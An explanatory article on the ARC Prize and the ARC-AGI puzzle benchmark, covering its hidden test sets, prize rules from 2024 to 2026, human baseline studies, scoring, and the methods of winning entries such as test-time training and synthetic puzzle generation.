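# The ARC Prize and its 85% target on the hidden ARC-AGI test

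## The puzzles, the hidden test sets and the rules of the prize

The ARC Prize is a yearly contest for computer programs that solve abstract picture puzzles. François Chollet, who wrote the deep-learning library Keras, and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched it on 11 June 2024 with more than $1 million in prize money. The puzzles come from a test that Chollet published in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The founders renamed it ARC-AGI for the contest, adding the abbreviation for artificial general intelligence. They set aside their largest award, the Grand Prize, for a program that solved 85% of a hidden set of these puzzles. No entry reached 85% in 2024 or 2025. Four did in 2026, after the organisers had changed what the Grand Prize was for.

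The 2024 contest used Chollet's original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-2, a harder collection in the same format, replaced it in March 2025 and stayed in use through 2026. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small interactive games with unstated rules and has its own contest track.

### One puzzle from start to finish

An ARC puzzle, or task, shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. In every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid, the test input. The data files record colours as digits, with 0 for the black background. A made-up task, much easier than most real ones, could look like this:

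```
             input        output

Example 1    2 0 0        0 0 2
             0 0 0        0 0 0
             0 0 0        0 0 0

Example 2    0 0 0        0 0 0
             3 3 0        0 3 3
             0 0 0        0 0 0

Example 3    0 0 0        0 0 0
             0 0 0        0 0 0
             4 0 5        5 0 4

Test         6 0 0        ?
             6 7 0
             0 0 8
```

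The first example fits several rules. The coloured cell could have slid to the right-hand edge, or the whole grid could have made a quarter-turn clockwise or been mirrored left to right. The second example eliminates the quarter-turn, which would have made the bar of 3s vertical. The third eliminates sliding, which would have pushed the 4 against the 5 and produced 0 4 5 instead of 5 0 4, so the rule is to mirror the grid. Mirroring the test input gives 0 0 6 in the top row, 0 7 6 in the middle and 8 0 0 at the bottom.

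Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and often combine several rules. The solver must also work out how large the answer grid should be. Because the rules change from task to task, practice on one task helps little with the next.

Chollet explained this design in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. A program can become very good at a fixed activity such as chess through enormous practice or because its makers built in their own knowledge, but neither reveals much about its ability to learn. Chollet therefore defined intelligence by how efficiently a system turns a little experience into competence at things it has not met before. In a passage that ARC Prize (2024) quoted the day after the launch, he called it "a conversion rate" between information about part of a situation and the ability to perform well across many future ones. Each task gives only three or four example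 pairs and uses a new rule, so the solver has little experience to draw on and cannot be sure what it will face next.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, a program submits two answers for every test grid and earns a point if either one matches the correct grid in every cell. The final score is the average over all the test outputs.

In 2024 the deciding set held 100 tasks, so 85% meant about 85 of them. In 2025 and 2026 it held 120, so 85% meant about 102. These counts are approximate because some tasks have more than one test grid. For example, the winning score in 2026, 91.25%, would come to 109.5 tasks out of 120.

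### Who can see which tasks

The test only works if neither a program nor its makers have access to the tasks in advance. The organisers divide the tasks into four sets, with different degrees of secrecy.

| Set | Who can see the tasks | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anyone | Building and training a program |
| Public evaluation | Anyone | Self-testing on harder tasks |
| Semi-private | The organisers, and in passing the companies whose models they test | Testing commercial models; live contest standings since 2025 |
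| Private | A small number of trusted people | Final contest ranking |

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2024) explained in *On the "ARC-AGI" $1 Million Reasoning Challenge* that the original collection had 400 training tasks, 400 harder public evaluation tasks and 200 unpublished ones. The 100 tasks that decided the contests came from the unpublished group. The organisers added the semi-private set in June 2024.

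Scores on the published tasks run high for more than one reason. Companies train language models on text from GitHub, the code-sharing site where the public tasks and their solutions are posted, so a model may have already seen the answers. A programmer can also look at the tasks a program fails and patch it until it passes them. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reported that icecuber, the program that won the 2020 contest, solved 39% of the public evaluation tasks but only 17% of the semi-private ones. Icecuber contains no language model, so training on GitHub cannot explain the drop. Its author's tuning could explain it, as could a difference in difficulty, since the organisers found signs that the public tasks were easier and had never calibrated the sets against each other.

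The distinction caused confusion within a week of the launch. Buck Shlegeris, an AI researcher, announced that his colleague Ryan Greenblatt had scored 51% with OpenAI's GPT-4o, far above the previous best of 34%. Mitchell pointed out that Greenblatt's figure came from public tasks and the 34% from private ones.

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' computers, and testing one means sending every task there. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* requires the companies to agree to keep none of this data, but acknowledges that some may still leak over time. To guard against leaks, the organisers also release a new version of the test roughly once a year. They watch the gap between public and semi-private scores, because a gap that narrows over the years may mean the semi-private tasks are leaking.

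Scores can leak a little information about tasks that contestants never see. If a team submits a new version of its program every day and keeps the changes that raise its score, the program will eventually suit those 100 tasks better than ARC tasks in general. This was a real risk in 2024, when the live standings came from the private set. ARC Prize (2024) counted 19,423 submissions from 1,451 teams that year. Partway through the contest, ARC Prize cut the daily allowance from five submissions to three to limit overfitting. The following year, it based the live standings on the semi-private set and scored entries on the private set only once, after the contest closed.

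### The terms of the 2024 contest

Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning competitions, hosts the contest. Teams upload their code and any trained models it needs, and Kaggle runs them on its own hardware against the hidden tasks. In 2024 that hardware was a single P100, a graphics chip that Nvidia released in 2016, and each program had up to 12 hours to run. An earlier ARC contest had allowed five hours on a weaker chip. The organisers loosened the limit because the best entry of 2023 had used all its time.

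Contestants complained most about the remaining limits. ARC Prize replied that efficiency was part of what it wanted to measure. With enough hardware, a program can list combinations of grid operations and try each against the examples until one fits. The organisers believed that anyone with a data centre could solve ARC-AGI-1 this way at a tolerable price, and they did not want to reward it. Mitchell also wrote that she would be disappointed if brute-force search solved the test without anything like human abstraction. ARC Prize admitted that it did not know how much computing the problem needed and that it had to "pick a starting line somewhere" for the limits.

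The rules ban internet access to keep the private tasks from leaking and to stop entrants from getting outside help. The ban also excludes the best-known AI systems, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the trained weights of models such as GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini. Users can reach these models only over the internet, which a program on a sealed Kaggle machine cannot do. Teams could use models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 3, by including them in their entries, provided they fitted on the chip. Greenblatt's GPT-4o method was ineligible because it needed internet access and took more than 12 hours to run.

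To collect any money, a team had to publish its code and method for anyone to reuse. Knoop and Chollet saw this as a way to counter the secrecy of the large AI companies. If somebody solved ARC-AGI privately, the two planned to keep the prize open until someone else did so publicly.

The 2024 Grand Prize was raised from $500,000 to $600,000. Mitchell gave the lower figure about two months after the launch, and ARC Prize listed the higher one on its home page that autumn, so the increase probably came between the two. The prize was still $600,000 when *ARC Prize 2024*, the technical report on the contest (Chollet, 2024), came out in December, and ARC Prize (2025) confirmed the next month that it had gone unclaimed. Smaller awards totalling $125,000 went to the leading teams and the best papers.

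### What changed in 2025

The second contest used ARC-AGI-2 and ran from 26 March to 3 November 2025. ARC Prize raised the Grand Prize to $700,000, which up to five teams would split if they passed 85% on the private set. If no team did, the money would carry over to a later year.

The most consequential new rule, in force from 2025 on, required teams to publish their code before they learned their final score. In 2024, submissions closed on 10 November and teams had until 24 November to publish. The standings showed private-set scores throughout, so a team could see how well it had done before deciding whether the prize was worth giving its method away. From 2025 on, teams also had to release their own work under a licence that gives up nearly all rights, and any outside code or model they used needed at least a licence that permits public sharing.

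Kaggle also doubled the computing power, to a machine with four Nvidia L4 chips, and the organisers valued the computing available to each entry at about $50. That is a tighter constraint than the "approximate $2.5/task efficiency" that the same rules give for the Grand Prize. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger's paper on their 2026 entry, counts 240 tasks in the semi-private and private sets together. Fifty dollars over 240 tasks is about 21 cents each, close to the $0.20 per task that *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the contest's technical report, gives for the leading entry.

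### The Grand Prize of 2026

For the third contest, which opened on 25 March 2026, the organisers separated the Grand Prize from the 85% mark. On the official terms, ARC Prize divided $700,000 for the ARC-AGI-2 track into three pots:

- $275,000 in progress prizes for the top eight teams, from $75,000 for first place down to $15,000 for eighth.
- $275,000 as the Grand Prize, for the best written account of a solution. Judges rated each account from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria and averaged the marks.
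- $150,000 as a bonus for the first eligible solution to reach 85% on the private set.

An entry could therefore pass 85% without winning the Grand Prize, or win it with a much lower score. A score of 85% would have unlocked $700,000 in 2025, but by the year contestants reached it, the reward for that score had fallen to about a fifth of that amount.

An earlier copy of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* page, from before the opening in March, set out different terms, though it may have been a draft. The top scorer would have received $425,000 if they made their code open, gave an interview and used an acceptable type of solution. The next four teams would have shared $75,000, and the bonus for reaching 85% was $200,000. The organisers said that this was ARC-AGI-2's last year as an official Kaggle contest, so they would award the grand prize to the top scorer whatever the score. The total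 was the same $700,000, but a top team that also reached 85% could have taken $625,000.

News reports of the results did not make this distinction. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, wrote that passing 85% unlocked the final Grand Prize, and EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) credited the award to the top scorer, Yi-Chia Chen, without mentioning a write-up. Chen may well have won it, but his score alone could not have secured it under the official terms. Faisal also reported that all four teams above 85% shared the $150,000 bonus, although the published wording reserved it for the first.

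### The separate track for commercial models

Many people, including the organisers, wanted to know how the commercial models barred from the prize would do. In June 2024 the organisers opened a second leaderboard, ARC-AGI-Pub, which allowed internet access and any amount of hardware. It ranked entries by their score on the public evaluation tasks, and the organisers reran high-scoring programs on the semi-private set to check that the two results agreed.

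The leaderboard limited spending instead of hardware, and no entry could cost more than $10,000 to run. ARC Prize refunded up to $2,500 of that cost, from a $150,000 fund, to entrants who beat the previous best score by at least one percentage point. The organisers made entrants pay the rest to encourage them to write more efficient programs. Leaderboard scores could not win the Grand Prize or any other prize.

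The organisation behind both tracks expanded in the meantime. Knoop and Chollet had paid for the first year themselves. In January 2025 they announced the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit with Greg Kamradt, who had helped run the 2024 contest, as its president. The Foundation now dates its founding to April 2024, and ARC Prize was already a nonprofit company when it launched that June, so the January announcement was more an expansion and a change of leadership than a beginning. The Foundation now takes donations from AI companies and individuals, and publishes their names. ARC Prize says sponsors get no access to the hidden tasks and no say over what it tests or when it publishes.

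In November 2025 the Foundation announced ARC Prize Verified, a programme in which it measures models' scores itself on a hidden set. For the grid puzzles, a commercial model receives the task and returns an answer grid. It cannot search the web or run code unless the Foundation declares otherwise. Each result comes from a single run, which may cost up to $10,000. The Foundation chooses which models to test. A company that sells access to its models needs monthly revenue above $10 million to qualify, on the theory that a business with many paying customers has less reason to tailor a model to one test. If the Foundation tests a model before release, it publishes the score within 30 days of the release, and sponsors cannot ask for a longer delay.

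Independent developers can submit open-source systems built on commercial models to a community leaderboard. The Foundation does not check these submissions by default, but it may run an exceptional one on the semi-private tasks. It then accepts the score only if the public and semi-private results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, whose public tasks are easier than its semi-private ones, or within 3 points on ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are better matched. Three outside academics, including Mitchell, review the policy but not each result.

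Verified scores and contest scores come from different tasks and budgets. Ten thousand dollars spread over the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2 is about $83 a task, about 400 times the limit for a contest entry.

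## Why the target was 85%, and how people score

The founders of ARC Prize chose 85% partly from research on how people score and partly by judgment. They first presented it as the human level. In the week of the launch, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open (2024) quoted their wording: "Humans easily score 85% in ARC." One day after the launch, ARC Prize withdrew the claim that 85% was the average human score on the public evaluation tasks. Researchers had tested people only on the easier training tasks.

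In the same update, the organisers said they had considered a target as high as 95 to 100%. They settled on 85% because of the published research, and because it seemed high enough to count as a solution but low enough to allow for flaws in the test. They also called it "somewhat arbitrary", and they gave no reason for choosing 85% over 80% or 90%.

Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, that average people had "scored about 85" and that any smart person should manage 90 to 95%. Patel doubted that the people tested, who worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online jobs, were average. Mitchell, in *On the “ARC-AGI” $1 Million Reasoning Challenge*, connected the target to an 84% average from a New York University study of such workers. She thought 84% was probably too high an estimate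 for the harder task sets.

### Three measurements on the original puzzles

The 84% figure for human performance came from Johnson, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and flexible*. They recruited 95 Mechanical Turk workers and gave each of them 10 tasks from a pool of 40. Participants had three attempts at each task and learned after every attempt whether it was right. The average success rate was 83.8%, and 38.1% of participants solved the hardest task.

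These 40 tasks were easier than the ones in the contest. Johnson and colleagues drew them at random from the training-set tasks that had a single test grid and an answer no larger than 15 by 15 cells. The program that won the 2020 contest solved 57.5% of them, compared with about 21% of the hidden tasks.

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested people on all 400 training tasks and all 400 public evaluation tasks. Their 1,729 participants also came from Mechanical Turk. Most received five tasks each, and about 10 to 12 people tried each task. Participants again had three attempts, but LeGris and colleagues also reported the success rates after one and two:

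| Attempts allowed | Training tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Two | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Three | 76.2% | 64.2% |

The contest allows two attempts, so the closest human comparison is the two-attempt average of 60.2% on the evaluation set, about 24 points below the 2021 figure. Most of that difference comes from which tasks people were given. With three attempts, people averaged 83.8% on the 40 small tasks used in 2021, 76.2% on the full training set and 64.2% on the evaluation set. Removing the third attempt lowered the evaluation set average by another four points.

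Dropouts make the averages less certain. Of the 946 people who started on the evaluation tasks, 242 left before finishing. LeGris and colleagues calculated a lower bound by counting all the missing tasks as failures and an upper bound by counting them all as successes. With two attempts per evaluation task, the bounds are 52.4% and 65.4%. Even the upper bound is almost 20 points below 85%.

The highest human scores came from two people who each tried all 100 tasks in the ARC-AGI-1 private set. According to Chollet, they scored 97% and 98%, and together solved every task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum post on the later human data, notes that the organisers gave no further information about the pair, who were probably not a random sample. Nobody measured average people on the private set, which *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) described as generally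 harder than the public evaluation set.

A score of 85% was therefore well above average for an online worker and well below the best human results, but many ordinary people could probably reach it. In the study by LeGris and colleagues, 33.8% of participants solved every evaluation task they tried and 16.7% solved none. If everyone had been equally able and every task equally hard, only about 11% would have solved five out of five, and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Participants who dropped out after trying only one or two tasks inflate both groups, but there were too few of them to explain the whole difference.

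### How a panel can score 100% when none of its members does

For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers ran their own human study. Chollet and colleagues paid 407 people $115 to $150 to attend 90-minute sessions, plus $5 for each task they solved. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. Many of those grids were not included in the finished test.

A task could advance only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. ARC Prize's leaderboard accordingly listed a "Human Panel" score of 100% for ARC-AGI-2. That figure describes the group. Suppose four people all try the same four tasks:

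| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | solved | solved | failed | failed | 50% |
| Ben | failed | solved | solved | failed | 50% |
| Cleo | failed | failed | solved | solved | 50% |
| Dan | solved | failed | failed | solved | 50% |

Two people solved each task, so the panel scores 100%, although nobody in it got more than half the tasks right.

The real averages were also far below 100%, and every estimate puts the average tester below 85%. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimated that the average tester scored 53% or less on the semi-private tasks, because about 4.8 of the 9 or 10 people who tried each task solved it. ARC Prize has listed an average of 60%. Chollet and colleagues gave 66% when they pooled all attempts and 75% when they averaged by task, though the post suggested that easy training tasks may have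 raised the second number.

The study may understate what people can do. Chollet and colleagues counted a task as attempted if a participant viewed it for more than five seconds. Participants also earned more by abandoning a hard task to find an easier one than by working on the hard one until the session ended.

The two-solver rule, however, is a weak test of whether a task is easy for people. If only one person in nine could solve a task, two or more of nine testers would still solve it about 26% of the time. The forum author argued that some very hard tasks must have passed this way, and that others may have more than one defensible answer.

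The leaderboard's human scores were 98% for one person on ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for a panel on ARC-AGI-2, so they don't show that the two versions were about equally easy for people. ARC Prize (2025) announced ARC-AGI-2 as having "the same relative ease for humans", while Chollet and colleagues wrote that its tasks required more deliberate thought than many ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which people could often solve almost at once.

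### Keeping 85% on a harder test

The rules of *ARC Prize 2025* kept 85% as the Grand Prize target for ARC-AGI-2. The published research originally cited for that target no longer applied, since it concerned ARC-AGI-1. If the average person scores between 53% and 66% on ARC-AGI-2, the target was 19 to 32 points above average, compared with about 25 points on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1.

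A score of 85% was much harder for programs to reach on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues reported that the winning program of 2024 scored 56% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and 2.5% on those of ARC-AGI-2. A team that reached 85% in 2026 had therefore done far more than the 2024 contest required.

The new target was at least easier to interpret, because Chollet and colleagues had sorted the tasks so that average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point across the public evaluation, semi-private and private sets.

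Chance also affects any score near the target, because a different selection of tasks would have given a somewhat different result. If the tasks are independent draws from a large pool, the standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is:

```
standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

100 tasks:  √( 0.85 × 0.15 / 100 ) = 0.036, or 3.6 points
120 tasks:  √( 0.85 × 0.15 / 120 ) = 0.033, or 3.3 points
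```

Here *p* is the share of tasks a program solves and *n* is the number of tasks. A program that could solve 82% of all such tasks would still reach 85% on 20% to 25% of 120-task sets. One that could solve 85% would reach Chen's winning score of 91.25% on only about 3% of them.

The calculation is approximate, and the true error is probably a little smaller because the organisers balanced the sets for difficulty instead of drawing them at random. Even so, a program that scores 84% may be as good as one that scores 86%. This error didn't affect the prize money, which depended on the score on one fixed set.

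### Counting moves against people in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 compares programs directly with people. It has 135 games, each with several levels. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* had described the aim as the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn, measured by the number of actions they take.

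The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that the program completes:

```
level score = ( human actions / program's actions )², up to 1.15
```

Suppose the human baseline for a level is 12 actions and a program takes 16. The program scores (12/16)², or about 56%, on that level. With 24 actions it would score 25%, and with 6 it would reach the 115% cap. It scores zero on any level it does not complete.

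Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels have weights of 1 through 5, which add up to 15. If the program took its 16 actions on the third level, that level would add 3/15 of 56%, or about 11 points, to its score for the game. A program that never finishes the fifth level can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays the others. The total score is the average over all games.

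The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, explains that squaring the ratio penalises wasteful play. Without squaring, a program that needed twice as many actions as people would still get half the credit. The paper's formula also squares the cap, which would allow 132% on a level, but its text and ARC Prize's current documentation give the cap as 115%.

Only actions in the game count. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a model can think for any length of time between moves without losing points. The formula therefore leaves out the computing cost that the Kaggle limits were meant to control.

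### Where the human baseline comes from

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, published in April 2026, describes a study of 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. They had one try at each game and no instructions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, perhaps because one total leaves out the low-effort sessions the organisers discarded.

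The organisers kept a game only if at least two people completed it, so "100% solvable by humans" again describes what a panel could solve as a group. ARC Prize published the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the hidden ones. All 10 people who played one game completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who played another did. Across the 25 games, players solved every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%.

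The baseline for each level was originally the number of actions the second-best player took. In April, ARC Prize changed it to the median player's count, because one lucky early choice could produce a count that nobody else could match by skill. It also raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%, so that a player who did very well on most levels could make up for a poor score on one. The two changes added about half a point to scores.

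The median covers only people who completed the level. If four of ten players finish it, the baseline is the third-best result among those four. A score of 100% therefore means matching a typical successful player, which is a higher standard than matching a typical player overall.

The forum user momom2 objected that the organisers had defined human performance as 100% without reporting what an average person would score, and called the contrast with AI scores below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that they had adjusted the measure until it gave the result they wanted. The 42% completion rate shows that the first complaint is fair. The second is weaker, because the organisers stop a model only after it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes scores at least about 4%. A model with a total score of 0.5% therefore failed to complete most levels.

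### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best commercial model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with 0.5% on the semi-private games. The scores rose quickly:

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

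A harness is the software around a model that stores its notes and controls when the model is called again. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes down, while the provider's adapter also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the earlier conversation when it becomes too long.

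OpenAI had argued for these features before GPT-6 Astra's results appeared. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed all six levels of one game with the two settings switched on. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% without the adapter, on a test where the best model had scored 0.5% six months earlier, so *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in crediting the harness with the 99.9%. But the adapter clearly helped. With the standard harness, the model scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum. With the adapter, it scored more than 98% at both settings and cost less to run. The most likely explanation is that, without the adapter, the model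 spent much of its effort working out again what it had already learned.

This adapter lets a model remember its earlier reasoning, which is useful in any game. The human testers could do this too, so a comparison with people is arguably fairer with the adapter than without it. By contrast, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes a harness that researchers at Duke University built around particular games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

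In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%. The contest results in December showed the same score and the gap of about 30 points between the two harnesses. Faisal also reported that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, on different hidden games and without internet access.

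Under the rules since April, a system can score 100% without matching the median human on every level, although ARC Prize has said that 100% means matching or beating the median human on all of them. Extra credit on some levels can make up for a shortfall on others. GPT-6 Astra, for example, used fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now plans a fourth version of the test, ARC-AGI-4.

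## How contest entries reached 85% between 2024 and 2026

When the ARC Prize opened in June 2024, the best program solved about a third of the private tasks. By November, contestants had raised that to 55.5%. ARC Prize then switched to a harder test, and the top score fell to 24.03% in 2025 before rising to 91.25% in 2026.

| Contest | Test | Winner | Private-set score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (before the prize) | ARC-AGI-1 | icecuber | about 20% |
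| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | the ARChitects | 53.5% |
| **Test changes** | | | |
| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC | 24.03% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model (Yi-Chia Chen) | 91.25% |

NVARC's 24% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 was a large advance over the ARChitects' 2024 program, which scored only 2.5% on the same test. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a "consistent 2.5–3×" drop from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for all approaches, but the ARChitects' score fell more than twentyfold.

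### Program search before the prize

The first ARC contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams, who competed for a $20,000 prize pool. The winner, icecuber, searched through combinations of hand-written grid operations, such as mirroring a grid or cropping it to one shape. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this style of program synthesis dominated for the next three years. Its weakness is that the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. A library of 100 operations gives 10,000 sequences of two and a million of three. The search also can't find a rule that needs an operation missing from the library, however long it runs.

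Neural networks did far worse at first. A network normally learns from many examples and then stops learning, which makes it poorly suited to tasks that each have a new rule. MindsAI, a small team led by Jack Cole, got around this by letting its network keep learning during the test. This method, called test-time training, had already produced the best score before the prize, and in 2024 it spread to most of the leading entries.

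### Test-time training, step by step

The ARChitects, three researchers from Germany, won the 2024 contest with a language model of 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. They had trained it on ARC-style puzzles beforehand, with each grid written out as a string of digits. For every hidden task, their program then went through roughly these steps:

1. **Make more examples.** The program turns and mirrors the grids, swaps colours and changes the order of the example pairs. A square has eight orientations and three examples have six possible orders, which already gives 48 versions of a task before any recolouring.
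2. **Retrain the model.** In each version the program hides the output of one example pair and trains the model to predict it from the others. To save time and memory, it adjusts only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original model alone.
3. **Generate candidates.** The retrained model answers the real test input in several orientations and colourings. The program undoes each change so that it can compare the answers.
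4. **Choose two.** The program scores every candidate across all the versions and submits the best two.

Every version must apply the same change to inputs and outputs. In the mirror puzzle from the first section, the rule was to flip the grid left to right. If the program gives all the grids a quarter-turn, the rule becomes a flip from top to bottom. The model then trains on a slightly different rule, which it can still infer from the examples, and turning its answer back gives a valid answer to the original task. The program trains only on pairs that the task displays, so it never needs the hidden answer.

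The last step matters because a model often prefers a wrong answer when it sees a task in one orientation and rejects it in another. MindsAI let the different versions vote. The ARChitects multiplied the probabilities that the model gave each candidate, as in this invented case:

| Candidate | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.030 |
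| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

Candidate A would win a simple vote because it ranks first in two of the three versions. Multiplying the probabilities puts it last because the model gave it a probability near zero in the third. The program would submit B and C.

All of this had to fit into the contest's 12 hours, which left about seven minutes for each of the 100 tasks.

*ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a later system that uses the same sequence of augmentation, brief retraining and scoring across several views. The system did not win a prize. Despite its title, the report is separate from the organisers' own paper on ARC-AGI-2.

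### The higher score that won nothing

MindsAI finished 2024 with 55.5%, two points above the ARChitects. That gap was about two tasks out of 100, too few to show which system was better. MindsAI chose not to publish its code, so it could not claim a prize. ARC Prize (2024) counted its score as the new record but gave first place and $25,000 to the ARChitects.

In 2025, ARC Prize began requiring teams to publish their work before they learned their final scores, which made it harder for teams to withhold it. MindsAI published its work that year and came third.

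In December 2024, Chollet reported that a large ensemble of Kaggle programs could reach 81% on the private set, although no single entry that year came close to 85%. The programs were evidently solving different tasks, and few tasks were too hard for all of them. This was a reason to doubt that ARC-AGI-1 would stay useful as a test for much longer.

### Writing a rule or drawing the answer

The two papers that won the top awards in 2024 help explain why combining programs worked so well. Wen-Ding Li and colleagues won the $50,000 first prize for comparing two ways to solve a puzzle. In induction, a model writes a short program for the rule, and running it produces the answer. In transduction, the model predicts the answer grid directly. For the mirror puzzle, an inductive model might write "reverse every row", while a transductive one would fill in the cells.

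Li and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same synthetic puzzles, starting from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, but the two solved different tasks. Induction was better at exact calculation and at rules with several parts, while transduction was better at rules that depended on loosely defined visual patterns. Because a computer can check a written program against the examples, they used a program's answer whenever they found a program that fitted the examples. Otherwise they used direct prediction.

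Ekin Akyürek and colleagues won second prize and $20,000 for measuring how much test-time training improves accuracy. On some sets of tasks, a model was up to six times as accurate with it as without it. Their 8-billion-parameter model scored 53% on the public evaluation tasks, and adding Li's program-writing models raised the score to 61.9%. That was slightly above the 60.2% that LeGris and colleagues had measured for people given two attempts. But a joint entry by the two groups scored only 47.5% on the semi-private tasks, so their combined approach matched human accuracy only on the public ones.

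### A harder test and 100,000 practice puzzles

The organisers designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist the methods that had worked until then. According to Case and Danger's summary, the organisers removed puzzles that brute-force search could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new one. Test-time training alone was no longer enough, as the ARChitects' score of 2.5% showed.

NVARC, a two-person team from the chipmaker Nvidia, won the 2025 contest with a language model of 4 billion parameters, half the size of the ARChitects' model from the year before. The team still retrained its model on every task and borrowed much from the ARChitects' published code, but it differed in how it trained the model beforehand.

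The team used much larger language models to invent about 100,000 new puzzles. These models merged descriptions of existing puzzles into more complicated ones, then wrote code to draw the input grids and several separate programs to produce the outputs. The team kept a puzzle only if enough of those programs agreed, which removed many puzzles with ambiguous rules or faulty code.

NVIDIA attributes this choice to the contest's time limit. Programs now had 12 hours for 240 tasks, or three minutes each if they took them one at a time. Models that reason at length in text were too slow on Kaggle's machines, so the team moved the difficult reasoning into the preparation of the puzzles. The contest set no limit on this preparation, and the running cost of about $0.20 a task does not include it.

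*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* concludes that adapting to a task during the test matters more than the scale of training beforehand. NVARC's result supports only part of that conclusion. Its small model shows that size was not decisive, but several other leading teams also used test-time training, and NVARC, with its large supply of synthetic puzzles, won by 7.5 points. The result also does not quite fit Chollet's definition of intelligence, which rewards learning from little experience, because NVARC's model had trained on a great many puzzles before the test, although none had exactly the same rules as the hidden ones.

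### Filling in a grid out of order

The ARChitects came second in 2025 with 16.53%, using a different kind of model. An ordinary language model writes a grid one cell at a time, from the top left to the bottom right, and cannot change a cell once it is written. If the colour of the first cell depends on a pattern further down, the model has to work out that pattern before drawing any of it.

The ARChitects replaced this with a masked diffusion model, which starts from a grid of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. They also recorded each cell's position by row and column instead of by its place in a string of digits, where two cells that touch vertically can be 30 places apart. Finally, they fed the model's provisional answer back into it so that it could improve the answer. The method can't start until the size of the answer grid is known.

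So many of the year's entries and papers used this kind of repeated correction that ARC Prize (2025) called 2025 the "Year of the Refinement Loop". The best evidence for its importance came from two very small networks outside the Kaggle standings.

### Taking the Hierarchical Reasoning Model apart

In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence announced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It had 27 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as NVARC's model, and was not trained on general text. Its design was inspired by the brain and had two connected parts, a slow one for abstract planning and a fast one for detailed computation. Sapient reported that HRM scored 40.3% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, more than some large commercial models, and suggested that the two-part design was responsible.

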